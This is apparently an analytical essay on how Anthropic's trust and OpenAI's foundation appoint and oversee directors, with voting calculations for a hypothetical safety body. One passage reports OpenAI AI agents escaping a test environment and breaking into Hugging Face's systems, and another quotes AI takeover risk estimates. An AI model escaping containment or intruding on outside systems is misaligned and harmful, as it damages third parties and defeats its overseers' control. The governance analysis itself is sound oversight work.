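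For now, he expects the founders to run the company, even though the trust's four directors, a majority of the seven, could remove Dario Amodei as chief executive if they agreed. They could not take away his seat on the board, which the founders' share controls, and he and his sister Daniela, the company's president, could still oppose whatever came next. The trust must also be able to fill all four seats with people it trusts, and the company can challenge its choice for one of them.

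### The employee vote on a designated director

One of the trust's four seats is a "designated" seat with special rules. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report on the October filing, describes a check.

1. The trust chooses someone for the designated seat, or decides to remove the person who holds it without alleging misconduct.
2. The nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve that decision.
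3. If the committee refuses, the company's employees decide the matter by a vote.

The trust can fill its other three seats, or remove the designated director for misconduct, without this procedure. The employees presumably vote with their Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the company planned to give employees a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues, and this looks like one of those issues.

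The seat subject to this check decides who has a majority, because the trust fills three seats freely and the founders' share fills three. Suppose the trust wants to replace a designated director who keeps siding with management over safety warnings. If the committee refuses and the employees back the refusal, that director stays, and management can win by four votes to three. If the seat is empty and the employees reject the trust's candidate, the board may be stuck at three votes each until the dispute ends. If the old tie-breaking rule still applies, the chief executive would have the deciding vote until then.

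Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the nominating committee, which may challenge the trust. Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows a founder to serve on it, and according to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board. However, one member cannot decide for the whole committee, and the employees may side with the trust.

It is hard to predict how Anthropic's employees would vote. The co-founders have no Class E stock, so they cannot vote as employees, and some staff joined because of the company's stated concern for safety. But many employees own shares or hope to, and they work for the managers the trust might be trying to restrain. At OpenAI in 2023, most staff backed the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees would be voting on a single director, not on their chief executive, but they would probably see little difference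 if the trust wanted the new director in order to dismiss Amodei.

There is also a reasonable case for the check. Without it, five trustees whom nobody outside the trust elected could choose a majority of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies, and no one could object to a bad choice. Employees know the company well and would notice a plainly unsuitable candidate. The check also preserves much of the trust's power, because the founders cannot block a candidate unless the employees agree.

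### Who can change or end the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues wrote that a single set of rules for materially changing the trust or its powers applied across the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company. They listed three ways to make such a change.

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree to it, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
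- A supermajority of stockholders could approve it without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe" for undoing the experiment if it went wrong. The supermajority required would rise as the trust gained power, however, making the experiment harder to undo as the stakes grew. Some early critics concluded that the trust might be powerless, because Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders strongly opposed.

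loops looked for the override in the charter as Anthropic had amended it in September 2026, and did not find one. The charter does contain a procedure for turning the trust's share into ordinary common stock, but this needs the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stockholder. loops therefore presumed that the override was in the trust agreement. If so, the charter and the trust agreement no longer match in the way that Morley and colleagues described, or the rules work through some other contract that the public cannot see.

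Mowshowitz, who read the October filing, wrote that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He was probably referring to the vote on the designated director, which can defeat the trust's choice for one seat but, as reported, cannot abolish the trust or take away its other three seats. If so, his remark is compatible with the other two accounts, which concern the trust's existence.

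Most likely, then, the trustees and stockholders can now change the trust by agreement, and a large enough majority of stockholders can still change or end it without the trustees. The trustees and directors should have lost their power to change it together when the trust gained the right to appoint a majority of the board. None of this can be confirmed without the trust agreement, and Anthropic may have changed the rules before it listed.

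If the override still exists, the listing probably made the founders essential to it. Their special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors could not reach even a simple majority without them. The founders could not reach a high threshold alone either. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven also owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, which brings their total to at least 55% of the general vote. If the override required two-thirds, for example, they would need about a quarter of the remaining votes. All this assumes that the override counts votes in the same way as other stockholder decisions, which it may not.

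The October filing also covers the possibility that the Class T share will disappear or pass to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so they would be a weak substitute for a trust that can replace the directors.

### The unpublished agreements

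On October 7, the trust agreement was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that the trust seems to have joined. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. loops thought the stock market listing might lead to the documents being published, but it is unclear whether it has.

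The voting agreement could matter as much as the trust agreement because, as loops pointed out, it might oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way. An investor or founder who had secured such a promise could influence who fills the trust's seats without holding any Class T stock. Nothing shows that the agreement contains such a promise, but the charter alone does not rule it out.

Secrecy also makes it harder to establish what the trust can do beyond choosing directors. Bilanz reports that it can block important decisions, but Anthropic and its lawyers mention only a right to advance notice. Both could be true if an unpublished agreement gives the trust a veto. Bilanz may also have meant that the trust could block decisions through the directors it chooses.

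This secrecy is the most serious objection to the trust, because it prevents outsiders from judging the other objections properly. There may be good reasons to keep parts of the agreements private, such as details about how the company protects its models, but those reasons would hardly apply to the rules for choosing trustees or ending the trust. Anthropic asks the public to trust this structure with decisions about a technology it considers potentially catastrophic, so it is fair to expect the company to publish at least those rules.

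### The founders' influence on the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the founders took part. Kevin Frazier, the law professor, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both points seem right. Founders who sincerely want a check on themselves are well placed to find people who understand the mission, but they are likely to prefer people who broadly agree with them about how to pursue it.

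Four of the original five trustees have since left, which weakens the direct link, but the company still has some influence over their successors because the trustees must hear the views of its directors and chief executive before they choose. One-year terms let the trustees drop an ineffective colleague quickly, as Morley and colleagues intended, but the short terms also add to the company's influence, because a trustee who annoys the others by quarrelling with the company can lose the position within a year.

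The rules keep trustees from owning Anthropic's shares, but they evidently did not prevent Cuéllar from taking a senior job at the company. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But other trustees now know that such a move is possible, and a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to avoid confronting the company. A rule against working for Anthropic for a few years after leaving the trust would reduce this risk with few drawbacks, though it might put off some candidates.

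### The shortage of AI safety specialists

Anthropic's 2023 announcement listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, and the October filing uses the same list. Yet none of the four current trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety. Christiano was the clearest specialist among the founding group, and his departure left the trust without anyone of comparable background. The directors the trust has chosen come from software, entertainment, corporate finance and medicine.

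The choices are easier to defend if the board's main task is to judge managers rather than models. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry, so he has experience judging whether evidence is good enough to release a product that could harm people. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and advised the government on defence technology. Bernanke dealt with a financial crisis in which many institutions had underestimated the same risks. People with this much experience may also be more willing to stand up to a chief executive than a younger researcher who depends on the AI industry for work.

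But directors get most of their information from managers, and somebody has to notice when a reassuring test result does not prove much. Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee named in KSL's report, has a background in testing AI models. Directors can hire advisers and trustees can ask the company for information, but both groups need to know which questions to ask. The trust could remedy much of this by filling its two vacancies with safety specialists, one as its fifth trustee and the other as its fourth director. If the empty board seat is the designated one, the nominating committee could refer that choice to the employees.

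### The complaint from investors

Other critics think that the trust and the founders have too much power over investors. Kahn reports their complaint that public stockholders have little say over the company's direction. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of a vote, and argued that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

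The trust's defenders can accept this complaint more easily than the founders can. Anthropic created the trust so that most directors would not depend on investors, and the buyers knew about it when they bought their shares. The founders' 50.1% is harder to justify on the same grounds. It protects the company from investors who care only about profit, but it also protects the founders if their judgement fails. The trust would then be the main remaining check on them, and it would need all four of its seats to outvote the founders' directors.

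## OpenAI's self-perpetuating board and the company it now appoints

Anthropic created a trust to choose most of its directors. OpenAI left that power with the nonprofit it grew out of, whose directors choose one another. Since October 2025, the nonprofit's directors have also chosen every director of the company that makes ChatGPT, mostly from among themselves.

### How the nonprofit's directors chose one another

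OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit without shareholders. Its early bylaws, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's register of charities, made the sitting directors the organisation's only members. Only members could amend the bylaws, set the number of directors (then from one to seven), elect directors, or remove them at any time without giving a reason. The bylaws required an election every year, in which the sitting directors alone voted on who would fill their seats.

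In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, which the nonprofit's board also controlled. Microsoft and the other investors received a share of the profits but no board seats.

### The seat that came with a grant

Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI risk and now called Coefficient Giving, gained a seat on OpenAI's board through a grant it recommended in March 2017. The grant was for $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years. Under the terms set out in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Open Philanthropy received no equity. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger grant because it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership itself.

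Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He meant to encourage research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. After three years, Open Philanthropy would decide whether to renew the grant, based partly on whether its involvement was helping OpenAI advance AI safety.

The published terms gave Open Philanthropy no right to name Karnofsky's successor, and under the bylaws only OpenAI's directors could elect one. So the grant put one person on the board, which is much less than a right to appoint directors. Open Philanthropy could refuse to renew its funding, but that threat lost most of its force once Microsoft was investing far larger sums.

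According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Karnofsky resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board that September. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take his seat. If he did, he relied on his colleagues' goodwill. When Toner left two years later, nobody had to consult Open Philanthropy about her replacement.

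The conflict of interest was easy to foresee. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who both advised Open Philanthropy. Few people worked on AI safety then, and many of them knew each other well. An organisation with a true appointment right could have replaced Karnofsky with someone with no ties to a competitor. It is hard to say what Karnofsky achieved on the board, since directors rarely disclose what they argued for in board meetings.

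### Who held which power in November 2023

By 2023 OpenAI's directors could not agree on who should replace departed members, and the board shrank to six people as a result. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, summarises New York Times reporting that the directors had been fighting for over a year, notably about these vacancies. According to the same reporting, a group of researchers had earlier tried to persuade the board to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, failed, and left to form Anthropic.

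*Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from the time, explains that a majority of directors could add or remove board members. The board had six directors, so four votes were enough. On November 17, 2023, four directors voted to dismiss Altman and to remove him and the chair, Greg Brockman, from the board.

| Director | Role | Part in the removal | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and his seat | Back as chief executive within five days, and on the board in March 2024 |
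| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | Lost his seat, then resigned from the company | Returned to the company but not to the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it, then joined the staff's call for Altman's return | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of the website Quora | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | Left the board |
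| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Voted for it | Left the board |

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no details. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Brockman did not know about the meeting in advance, and the investors learned of the decision only after the board had made it.

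The employees had no vote, but they could leave. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to resign. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, made the threat credible. On November 20 it announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there, and the employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to follow. If they had gone, the board would have kept control of a company with almost no staff, and Altman would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit had no authority.

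The other investors had no formal say either, because their share of the profits gave them no influence over governance (Fortune, 2023). But OpenAI needed much more capital, which they could decline to provide. Toner later said that a company lawyer had also tried to pressure her, which she described as an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

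None of this took away the directors' legal powers. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three were a majority of the four who remained and could lawfully have refused to bring Altman back, but they negotiated with his side instead. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him and D'Angelo. Only the old board could formally choose the new one, but in practice candidates also had to be acceptable to Altman and the people who wanted him back. The new board later chose further directors and restored Altman's own seat, so its later members all owe their places, directly or indirectly, to that negotiation.

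The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in their relationship and a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. WilmerHale also concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

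The finding makes November 2023 a poor example of directors trying to stop a dangerous product. The episode still matters for safety, because a board that cannot trust what managers tell it cannot oversee safety well. Toner's complaint was largely about this lack of trust. In 2024 she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

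### Whether outside appointment would have changed the outcome

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg that the board could fire him and that this was important. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord after the board tried to fire Altman: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Suppose an AI safety organisation had held the right to fill three of the board's seats.

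There are good reasons to think events would have gone differently. The organisation could have filled its seats as they fell vacant, without waiting for Altman and his critics to agree on a candidate. The board would then have entered the crisis with more members, perhaps including someone who had dismissed a chief executive before. The organisation could also have paid for independent lawyers and helped the directors explain themselves, which they did badly. Altman's supporters would have gained little by pressing the appointed directors to resign, since the organisation could have replaced them with people who held similar views.

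But employees defeated the board by threatening to leave for Microsoft, which they could have done whoever appointed the directors. The old board already had the legal power to dismiss Altman and keep him out, so an appointment right would have added little at that moment. It might even have made the revolt worse, because employees who had been about to sell valuable shares were unlikely to welcome an outside group with no money at stake deciding their company's future. A safety organisation might also itself have preferred Altman's return to the whole laboratory moving to Microsoft.

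Altman would probably have returned with or without an appointment right, but the right would have made more difference to the board he returned to. Toner and McCauley lost their seats as part of the settlement, and their side had no further influence over who filled them. The safety organisation would instead have chosen their successors, and Altman would have had to work with directors whose selection he could not influence.

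### From dropping the nonprofit's control to keeping it

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI needed to avoid opposition from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general had opened a review two months earlier.

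In February 2025, OpenAI considered giving its nonprofit special voting rights as a defence against Musk, who was trying to buy control of the company (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*). The rights would also have answered critics of the planned conversion. In May, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control after deliberation and talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) gives the two attorneys general more of the credit, and describes the change of plan as following their "engagement and prompting".

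OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation.

### What the foundation can do

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main conditions, and Delaware's are nearly the same. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) adds the rule on removal by stockholders. Drecksler's *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that the rule on dismissing the chief executive emerged from expert evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

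| Decision about the company | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Appointing a director | The foundation's board alone |
| Removing a director | The foundation's board, or stockholders by a two-thirds vote. The other stockholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. |
| Halting a model's release for safety reasons | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, as well as the company itself |
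| Changing the mission, selling the company, or creating most new kinds of share that elect directors | The company, with the foundation's written approval |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Two-thirds of the company's directors who are not employees |

The foundation's powers to appoint directors and approve major changes last as long as it holds the Class N stock. These powers are better protected than those attached to many special shares, because the foundation must approve any change to the charter or bylaws that would harm its Class N rights in particular, even one made through a merger. But the foundation's board may give up the stock. The foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto over such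 a change, but the notice leaves some time to hire experts at the foundation's expense and go to court.

The stockholders' power to remove directors is a real but limited weakness. When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carries one vote and the foundation opposes a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares, including Microsoft's, would have to support it. Removal will become easier if new share sales dilute the foundation's stake. The stockholders also cannot choose a replacement, because the foundation fills the seat. They could still remove a director for putting safety before profit, and the other directors would see that they risked the same.

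Dismissing Altman now requires more agreement than it did in 2023. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's announcements, the company had nine directors, eight of whom were not employees. Six of those eight would have to vote to dismiss him, so any three could block his dismissal. The foundation could get round this by replacing the company directors who supported Altman, and the new company board could then dismiss him. The foundation had eleven directors, so replacing them would take six votes if it decides by ordinary majority, as most boards do. Two of the foundation's directors have no seat at the company, so the support of four of the eight could be enough, although those four would have to vote to remove their own colleagues.

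The company's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) benefits all of humanity. This rule is much stricter than the usual balancing duty at a public benefit corporation. A director who votes to delay a profitable model for safety reasons therefore has strong legal support. Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI has not explained publicly which issues count as "safety and security".

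The Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It has become more independent since OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, when Altman was one of its four members and it could only make recommendations to the full board. It now belongs to the foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the foundation and the company that would give the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security actions. The public has not seen that contract or the September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority.

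The great advantage of these conditions over Anthropic's arrangement is that two elected attorneys general can act if OpenAI breaks its promises, whereas only the company and certain stockholders can enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's trust. The attorneys general can also act if the foundation's directors neglect their duties, for example by keeping a company director who undermines the mission. Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. An official who loses interest, or who values OpenAI's jobs and taxes more than its mission, may do little with these powers.

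### The overlapping boards

The foundation has the right to appoint the company's directors, but all nine of them are also directors of the foundation, so this is not control by an outside body. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was for almost a year the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the information that its directors regularly share.

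OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together. The argument has some merit, because directors who sit on the company's board see its papers and question its managers every few weeks, while a separate foundation board might know little about the people it was supposed to judge.

But the overlap removes much of the point of an appointment right. Suppose the company's board approves a reckless plan for testing a new model. The foundation could replace the directors responsible, but they make up most of the foundation's board, so they would have to vote themselves out. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the foundation's power would be "effectively meaningless" if directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company. The attorneys general required these directors to take annual training on their separate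 duties, but that is a mild remedy for such a large conflict.

The foundation also has a financial interest in the company. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant could make the foundation favour speed when caution would serve the public better. These holdings let the foundation fund valuable charitable work, including work on AI safety, but they make it a less disinterested appointing body than Anthropic's trust.

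In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to both its own board and the company's. Their experience of large, regulated businesses is relevant, but neither appointment reduced the overlap between the boards or brought in a specialist in AI safety.

### The campaign's review after ten months

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the review, and they had opposed the original restructuring plan. They relied on public information, so several of their ratings are suspicions rather than findings.

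| Commitment | The campaign's rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation appoints and can remove company directors | Compliant | It still holds the Class N stock |
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| The committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | The contract is not public |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | Security incidents, above all the attack on Hugging Face |
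| The company gives the foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Several have business links with OpenAI, including Vélez and Vince, whose companies are customers |
| A second director serves only on the foundation's board | To be determined | OpenAI had until late October and had not yet named one |

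Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers. He said that besides making the two formal requests, the committee had delayed other models by asking questions, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. He did not say publicly which models these were or what worried the committee. Its requests may have been easy to accept because the delays were short.

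A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the company's cybersecurity tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". When the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. The power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because the agents were still in testing. The committee would have needed to learn of the problem early and use its wider authority over how OpenAI develops models.

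That would be difficult for a committee of part-time directors without their own staff. The campaign found that the foundation had hired people to make grants but, as far as the public record showed, nobody to oversee the company. The foundation had no chief executive either. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". The foundation can already change this, because the memorandum requires the company to provide reasonable services and resources free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The lack of oversight staff therefore seems to reflect what the directors have chosen to ask for.

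The review also asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would remain in force after a stock-market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. It had already said that the committee would oversee its investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

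The foundation soon dealt with one of the campaign's complaints. On September 9, 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano as a director and a member of the Safety and Security Committee. He became the second foundation director to observe the company's board without a vote, which satisfies Delaware's condition of two such directors within a year. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair. "Current" could mean already on the board in October 2025, though it is unclear whether California reads it so strictly.

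Christiano brings technical knowledge that the boards, apart from Kolter, largely lack. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, and the OpenAI Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by results they can verify.

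He has continued to speak freely since. In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10% and said of AI laboratories' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but he was clearly no less worried.

Christiano has one of the eleven votes at the foundation and none at the company. He probably has more influence on the committee, which is smaller and deals with the subject he knows best. The early bylaws let directors remove a colleague without giving a reason, and if that rule still applies, Christiano can stay only as long as most of the other directors want him there.

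## How many seats, which other powers, and how the right can be undone

Paul Christiano has one vote at OpenAI's foundation, so he can normally change its decisions only by persuading at least five colleagues. An appointing body with more seats relies less on persuasion, though how much less depends on the board's voting rules and the other powers that come with the seats. Suppose the hypothetical Pelham AI cuts its board from nine directors to seven, and the Dunmore Institute has the right to appoint some of them.

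### What one, three, four or seven seats would allow

Pelham's board normally needs four of its seven directors present for a quorum, and if all seven attend, four votes pass a decision. The charter or bylaws can raise either number under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*.

With one seat, Dunmore cannot pass or block anything unless other directors agree. But its director can read the board's papers, question managers and put objections on record. Because a Delaware board normally needs every director's consent to act without a meeting, the director can also insist on one, which would prevent managers from collecting approvals for a risky release by email overnight.

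With three of the seven seats, Dunmore's directors need one more vote for a majority when the whole board attends. The other four can outvote them if they all attend and agree, but Dunmore's three would win if two of the four were absent.

Four of the seven seats give Dunmore formal control. Its directors can dismiss the chief executive and delay a model. They can also stop almost any merger or charter amendment, because the board must approve these before stockholders vote. If they stay away from a meeting, the other three directors cannot form a quorum.

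If Dunmore held all seven seats, it could still win a vote when three of its directors opposed it. But it would have to find seven people able to oversee a large company, and it would take the blame for every decision on financing and pay as well as safety. The chief executive would have no seat unless Dunmore offered one.

Supermajority rules can let a minority of directors block a decision. Suppose Pelham's charter requires five votes of seven to release any model above a stated level of danger. Dunmore's three directors would then be a blocking minority, because the other four could not approve a release without one of them. If the charter required six votes, two directors could block a release, and if it required all seven, one could.

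A blocking minority has two major limits. It can stop a decision only if the charter requires a board vote on it. It also cannot initiate action, so Dunmore's three directors could not order a new test or withdraw a model already on sale.

High thresholds can hurt Dunmore too. If dismissing the chief executive also took five votes, even four appointed directors could not do it alone. According to loops, under earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, certain matters needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes.

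Dunmore would therefore do best to require a high threshold for releasing a dangerous model and an ordinary majority for pausing one or dismissing an executive. It should put the high threshold in the charter, because under section 242 in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, a charter clause that requires five directors' votes for a decision can be repealed only with the same five votes.

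### Why a majority of four is fragile

Suppose Pelham's managers want to release a model, Dunmore's directors think it is unsafe, and the board votes on a motion to delay it. The calculation below makes four assumptions:

- All seven directors attend, and each has one vote.
- Every director whom Dunmore did not appoint votes against the delay.
- Each appointed director holds firm under pressure with probability 0.8.
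- Each appointed director's choice is independent of the others' choices.

With four appointed directors, all four must hold firm, so the probability of winning is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. With five, one can give way, and the probability is 0.8⁵ + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2), or about 0.74. With six, two can give way, and the probability is about 0.90. The table also shows the results for decisions that need five votes.

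| Appointed directors | Chance of passing a motion that needs four votes | Chance of passing a motion that needs five votes | Chance of blocking a motion that needs five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.85 | More than 0.99 |

Four directors are twice as likely to block a release that needs five votes as they are to win an ordinary vote to delay a release. Three directors with a blocking right are also more likely to hold up a release than four without one.

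The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, but for a 90% chance of success, each of the four directors would have to hold firm about 97% of the time. The assumption that all three other directors are opposed is pessimistic. If one of them were equally likely to vote either way, the chance of success with four appointed directors, still at 0.8 each, would rise from 0.41 to 0.61.

The assumption that directors act independently is the least realistic, because a crisis usually puts pressure on all of them at once. If they always hold firm together or give way together, the chance of winning is 0.8, whether Dunmore has four seats or seven. Compared with independence, this raises the chance of winning with four directors and lowers it with six. If half of all crises affect the directors together and the other half affect them independently, the chance of winning is 0.60 with four directors, 0.77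 with five and 0.85 with six.

A severe crisis might also make each director less likely to hold firm. If the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and the directors still chose independently, four directors would win only about 6% of the time and six about 34%, so extra seats are a poor defence against pressure that strong.

If the majority is only four directors, Pelham's managers also know that they need to change just one appointed director's mind. Once the other three expect that person to give way, they have less reason to keep fighting. Even without pressure, one illness, resignation or conflict of interest is enough to end the majority, as happened when one of the four directors chosen by Anthropic's trust resigned.

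A fifth seat is the simplest remedy. Pelham's charter could instead give Dunmore's directors extra votes, so that they cast four between them even when one seat is empty. That would protect the majority against a vacancy, but not against a director who changes sides. Either remedy leaves founders and investors with less influence on the board, and they may refuse to grant the right at all.

### The powers that make a seat useful

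Dunmore must be able to remove its directors and fill their seats quickly. If it holds the only share in its class, it can normally do both without a stockholders' meeting, by signing a written consent and delivering it to the company. Section 228 of the Delaware Code allows this unless the charter forbids it. But directors who can be removed so quickly may defer to Dunmore when they should use their own judgement. Fixed terms would make them more independent, but Dunmore would have to wait longer to replace a director who had changed sides.

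Committee places matter because a Delaware board can give a committee nearly all its powers. At a company founded since July 1996, a committee cannot change the bylaws or recommend a merger to stockholders, but it can decide whether to release a model. If Dunmore had three seats, the other four directors could form their own committee and give it every decision about safety. The charter should give an appointed director a place on each committee that deals with models, and reserve the most serious decisions for the full board. This adds to the work of part-time directors, and a committee sometimes has good reason to exclude an appointed director, for example when it is investigating that director.

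Access to information has to go beyond directors' right to inspect company records. Dunmore, as a stockholder, can itself ask for board minutes, papers given to the board, and contracts Pelham has signed with other stockholders under section 122(18). If Pelham does not reply within five business days, Dunmore can go to court. But its purpose must relate to its interest as a stockholder, which is awkward for a nonprofit that cares only about safety. The court can order the release of other records, such as raw test results, only if Dunmore shows a compelling need for them and provides clear evidence that they are essential.

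Appointed directors would need a standing right to see test results as they come in and to question safety staff without managers present. They would also need a few staff of their own, since part-time directors cannot read thousands of pages of results. More access raises the risk of a leak and takes researchers away from their work.

The appointed directors should also have a budget for outside advice, and managers should not be able to cut it. Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on an outside expert, provided the expert was selected with reasonable care "by or on behalf of the corporation". An adviser whom Dunmore chose and paid privately might not meet this condition, so Pelham should pay the advisers and the board should authorise the appointed directors to choose them. Besides the expense, this would probably slow decisions whenever the directors' experts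 disagree with the company's.

Bylaws usually settle who can call a board meeting. If only the chair or chief executive can do so, a warning may have to wait until the next regular meeting, and the model may be on sale by then. Pelham could let any two appointed directors call a meeting at a day's notice and put items on its agenda. They might waste their colleagues' time with false alarms, but that is much less harmful than missing a real one.

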